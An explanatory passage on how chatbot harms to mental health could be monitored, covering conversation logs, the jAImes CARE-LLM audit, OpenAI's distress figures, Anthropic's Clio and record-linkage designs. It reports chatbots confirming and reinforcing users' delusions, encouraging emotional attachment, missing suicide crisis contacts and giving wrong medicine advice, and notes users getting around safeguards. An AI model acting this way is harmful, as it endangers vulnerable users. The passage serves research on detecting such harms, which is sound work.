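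Kirk and colleagues defined dose as how strongly the model sought a relationship, and counted repeated conversations separately. Attachment was highest at a moderate setting and lower at the strongest, perhaps because people found so much warmth from a machine off-putting. An assessor who expects harm to increase steadily with dose, as in the Naranjo question, could compare the two highest settings and wrongly conclude that the model's warmth did not contribute to attachment.

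In ordinary use, the user also helps determine the dose. Ms A encouraged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", so its replies partly reflected her own instructions. Mehta and colleagues studied this back-and-forth in 390,447 messages from 19 people, most of whom came through a support group for those who felt chatbots had harmed them. Their statistical model estimates how much each delusional message raises the odds of later ones, and how quickly the effect fades.

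Users' delusional messages had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but more than half of that effect was gone by the chatbot's next turn. The chatbot's messages had a weaker, longer-lasting effect on users. The largest accumulated effect was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones, and on average it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. Mehta and colleagues caution that this order of events does not prove causation. Something outside the conversation, such as another night without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional whatever the chatbot wrote.

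This makes it hard to interpret the obvious measure of dose, which is the number of replies that endorse a delusion. If sicker users draw more of these replies, the count will rise with the severity of the illness even if the replies do no harm. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the model's warmth in a way that users' instructions could not easily override. Investigators who have only existing conversations can't do that. But they could report several measures, such as hours of use, use at night and the number of endorsing replies, and check whether each rose before or after the user's symptoms did.

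## Monitoring conversations and linking them to outcomes

Every message to or from a chatbot passes through the provider's servers, which can record its text, its time and the model version that replied. In principle, an investigator could use these records to find out exactly how many hours a patient spent with the chatbot or how often it endorsed her delusion. Drug makers don't know when a patient takes a tablet or what she is thinking at the time.

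Logs can also contain things the user told nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who later died, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A search of her therapist's notes would probably not have found those thoughts.

The provider rarely learns what happens to a user after a conversation ends. She may have recovered, switched to another company's chatbot, gone into hospital or died. The log also lacks her diagnosis and medicines unless she mentioned them. Providers can miss even the harms that logs do record if they don't look for them. When some ChatGPT users lost touch with reality in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress,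 according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### Checking all 2,035 conversations

The fullest published check of a chatbot's logs covers jAImes, a free service that answers questions about Parkinson's disease and is run by Parkinson Stiftung, a German non-profit foundation. It uses a language model that takes its answers from 221 selected documents. The model is instructed not to diagnose or recommend doses, and to direct anyone who mentions suicide to emergency services.

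Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, examined all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of public use, between November 2025 and March 2026. The operators didn't change the models, instructions or documents in that time, so every user had the same version. The team calls its method CARE-LLM, and it has four steps:

1. Automated triage. A separate AI model read every conversation and rated the answers good (1,803 conversations), partially adequate (224) or inadequate (8). It flagged 212 conversations for human review.
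2. Expert review. Lange read the flagged conversations and those in which users had given negative feedback, 224 in all, and passed 45 to two neurologists. They confirmed five as critical.
3. Sampling. The neurologists also read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 that the model had rated good. They found critical errors in four.
4. Feedback. The team sorted the failures into three types, each with its own remedy. If the system had filled a gap in its documents with a confident guess, the remedy was to add documents and make it admit uncertainty. If a user had manipulated it, the team would revise its safety instructions. If it had mishandled a crisis, they would test the emergency procedure.

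Three of the five flagged failures involved suicidal thoughts. In two, the system gave emergency contacts but otherwise handled the crisis poorly. In the third, a person recently diagnosed with Parkinson's wrote about suicide and received no crisis contacts. The four failures in the random sample all concerned medicines. In one, the system inappropriately recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease, and in another it confused two drugs.

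The random sample is the most valuable part of the method. If 4% of all the conversations rated good contained a critical error, about 72 conversations did (95% interval 29 to 177), compared with the five the team found through flags and feedback. Lange and colleagues warn against combining the two results into an overall rate. The neurologists read all 100 sampled conversations but only 45 of the 224 in the other group, so they might have found more medicine errors by reading the rest. "Critical" also covers a wide range of errors, from the missed suicidal message to wrong details about a clinical trial and its lead researcher's workplace.

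A sample of 100 is too small to rule out the most serious failures. The neurologists found no mishandled suicidal message in it, but if 3% of the conversations rated good (about 54) had contained one, a sample that size would include none of them about one time in 20.

Mardi's company built jAImes and has a financial interest in it, and the foundation's president is also a co-author. Neither Mardi nor the president judged any conversations. The two neurologists have no ties to the company or the foundation, though they work in the same hospital department as the president.

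### What the neurologists could not see

The triage model ran only once, after the 129 days ended, so a suicidal message from November could have gone unread for four months. The team then revised the emergency procedure and confirmed that the failed conversation now triggers it. But they couldn't contact the user, because the service is anonymous. They reconsidered the anonymity and kept it, partly because people disclose stigmatised worries more readily when nobody can identify them.

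So nobody knows whether that person was harmed, or whether anyone acted on the wrong advice about medicines. Memantine needs a prescription, so a doctor would probably have caught that error. The system also told one user the wrong duration for a levodopa tablet's effect, which could have led a patient to change their dose times that same day. An answer that a neurologist rates as good can still do harm if it reassures someone who then delays seeing a doctor. CARE-LLM counts faulty answers, much as a malfunction report in MAUDE records a faulty pump whether or not it hurt anyone.

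The method would also miss harm that builds up slowly. The logs don't link different conversations by the same user, and half the conversations had no more than two messages. The woman who came to believe that her neighbours were sending her signals talked to a chatbot most evenings for five months. In logs like these, her chats would appear as more than a hundred unrelated conversations, many of them unremarkable.

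Expert review is also hard to extend to a large service. Flags and feedback led specialists to read 2.2% of the jAImes conversations. At that rate, specialists for a service with a million daily conversations would have to read about 22,000 a day. A small OpenAI team reads disturbing ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

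### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures from a provider's own logs. OpenAI published them on October 27, 2025.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
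| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. The user figure in the suicide row counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's February follow-up, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new estimates of distress. If the earlier shares had stayed the same, 0.07% would be about 630,000 people a week and 0.15% about 1.35 million. OpenAI had warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

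To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like and had outside clinicians review its definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations. OpenAI acknowledged it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases, but the announcement doesn't give the system's precision or recall.

For such rare signs, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose 0.04% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else. It will flag

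0.04% × 0.8 + 99.96% × 0.0004 ≈ 0.07%

of users, and more than half of them will be false positives.

The medical news site epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, which concluded that the share about mental health depends almost entirely on the definition used. The share was 0.21% when the researchers counted only identifiable real people seeking help for a psychological problem.

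Even a perfect detector would measure signs of distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Suppose 0.3% of users seriously consider suicide in a given week for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and half of them tell ChatGPT. The detector would flag 0.15% of users, even if ChatGPT had harmed nobody and had persuaded some of them to call a helpline. If growing trust led more of them to confide in ChatGPT, the figure would rise with no increase in suicidal thoughts.

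A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would still be 0.07%. If they were different people each week, it would be 3.6%.

How ChatGPT replied to these users is more informative about the product. OpenAI estimated that, in actual use, an update to GPT-5 reduced by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations. But it did not publish the rates themselves, which could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 60% to 21%. It published scores for more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, where compliance with the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

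### How Clio summarises conversations

OpenAI searched for signs it had defined in advance. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, without having employees read users' conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
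2. Software groups conversations with similar answers into clusters, and Clio discards clusters that contain too few users or conversations.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Claude checks the summaries, and Clio removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

The woman's conversations might end up in a cluster called "Seek confirmation of being watched by neighbours". An analyst would see that title, a summary and a count, but nothing she wrote.

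In a test, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations to the correct topic. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from a test on 5,000 real conversations, but they could not guarantee privacy mathematically because the summaries are free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify people from data Anthropic had prepared for release, and failed.

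The minimum cluster size protects privacy but can also hide rare harms. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, a pattern that occurs in fewer than one in 5,000 can't form its own cluster in a sample of 250,000. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. Claude rated 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. It rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential for distortion, for example because the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, it found evidence that the user's view had been distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is likely an underestimate, because people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

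Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation the human didn't rate severe.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Selecting conversations for review based on negative feedback, as CARE-LLM does, would therefore tend to miss them.

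Anthropic advises against using Clio's clusters to estimate how common a harm is. The instructions for naming clusters favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a cluster's title can sound worse than most of its conversations. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Sharma and colleagues calculated their overall rates from the fixed severity levels instead. But they used cluster sizes to estimate how common particular behaviours were among the moderate and severe conversations, so those estimates are less reliable.

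Researchers using Anthropic's Clio could study only single conversations, for privacy reasons. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the tool never analyses any specific individual's behaviour. It therefore can't show whether someone whose conversation appears in a cluster later went to hospital.

### Asking patients for their chats

To find out what happened to users, investigators have to link conversations to health records. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that monitoring could ideally extend to health outcomes in the long term, but that this may be difficult because different organisations hold the data.

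The simplest way to link conversations to outcomes is to ask patients for a copy of their chats and permission to read their medical records. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes one of the first studies planned to compare the two, by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist, hopes to find signs in the chats that predict a crisis. Companies could then use those signs to restrict access or, for children, to alert parents. López González wrote before the study began, and so reports its aims but no findings.

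Such a sign could give warning without being a cause. One of Sarma's patients, for example, takes a lot of showers when becoming manic.

Patients who donate their chats give up a great deal of privacy. The chats may contain far more than the patients have told their doctors, along with details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

Donors are also unlikely to be typical. People who believe they are under surveillance may be the least willing to hand over their messages, and people who have died can't consent. Others may delete embarrassing messages. Suppose 30% of people use chatbots heavily, whether or not they have psychosis. Among people with psychosis, 40% of heavy users donate because they suspect the chatbot played a part, compared with 10% of the rest. Among people without psychosis, 10% donate regardless of use. Heavy users would make up 63% of the donors with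 psychosis and 30% of the others, so the odds of heavy use would look four times as high in people with psychosis even though there is no real difference.

The provider's conflict of interest matters least here, because the provider can't block the study or choose the patients. But it still decides what a downloaded chat history includes, such as whether the model's name appears.

### Matching records through a third party

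A trusted third party could match many more people without showing conversations to the hospital or diagnoses to the provider. Both organisations would use the same secret key to convert each person's email address and date of birth into a code. The third party would match the codes and replace them with study numbers. The provider would then supply data such as hours of use, model versions and the number of replies that endorsed a delusion, and the hospital would supply diagnoses and dates of admission. Analysts would receive the combined data without names or conversation text.

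Investigators could use this to test whether OpenAI's signs of distress predict a crisis. If the system flagged 1,000 users in one region, the matched records would show how many of them went into hospital during the next month, compared with similar users it had not flagged. The comparison would not show whether ChatGPT caused any crisis.

Removing names would not make the data anonymous. A relative might recognise someone from an admission date and a pattern of use at night. Anyone who obtained the key could also run known email addresses and birth dates through the same process and look for matches. A leak could expose both a person's psychiatric diagnosis and their use of a chatbot.

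Many users would not be matched because they have no account, share one, or gave the hospital a different email address. If investigators counted those people as non-users, any real effect would look smaller. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 patients use a chatbot that raises their risk of a crisis from 1% to 2%. If only half the users are matched, the risk will appear to be 2% among users and 1.25% among everyone else, so a doubling will look like a 1.6-fold increase. Requiring consent would protect privacy better but bring back some of the selection bias seen with donated chats.

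The provider would have more influence than in a donation study, because it could refuse to take part and would decide how to count harmful replies. It also has reasons to avoid a damaging result. In California, a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and plaintiffs could try to use such a result as evidence. An agreement that fixed the definitions in advance and gave the provider no veto over publication would reduce this influence.

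No provider of a general-purpose chatbot seems to have published a study that links its logs to health records in this way. However, Anthropic tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude use, so a provider can connect its logs to other information about people who agree.

### Giving researchers and regulators access

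Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a trial in which three outside groups studied data from April and May 2026. Each chose its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations using Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups received summaries and counts but no conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop them from publishing unflattering results.

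Users lost little privacy, but the groups couldn't read conversations to check whether Claude had understood their questions. Anthropic removed one set of results from the University of Oxford's data because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had made them misleading. It also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters, mostly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. Both decisions may well have been sensible, but outsiders have to trust the company on them. The data also excluded business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude, so it would miss conversations in a companion app running on Claude.

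OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent anonymised patterns to Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to make simulated users in crisis more realistic, then ran more than 50,000 conversations between these simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so the apps people used may have behaved differently. Simulated users have no medical records, so the study can compare products but can't show what happened to real users.

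Both projects depended on companies agreeing to take part. A regulator with the legal power to demand answers could instead send every provider the same query, much as the FDA's Sentinel system does with many insurers. Each provider would run the query on its own logs and return totals by region, week and model version. Investigators could compare these totals with hospital admissions in the same regions, although including people who don't use chatbots would dilute any effect on users.

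Compulsory queries would avoid the selection bias of donated chats and voluntary studies but would still miss people who run models on their own computers. Users would also have no say in whether a government used their conversations. If people thought officials could see individual records, some might stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, as the jAImes team feared would happen if its service were not anonymous. Returning only totals would reduce that risk but leave the provider in charge of counting its own failures. The regulator could check the count by having testers hold a known number of conversations containing signs of psychosis, without telling the provider which ones, and seeing how many the query found.
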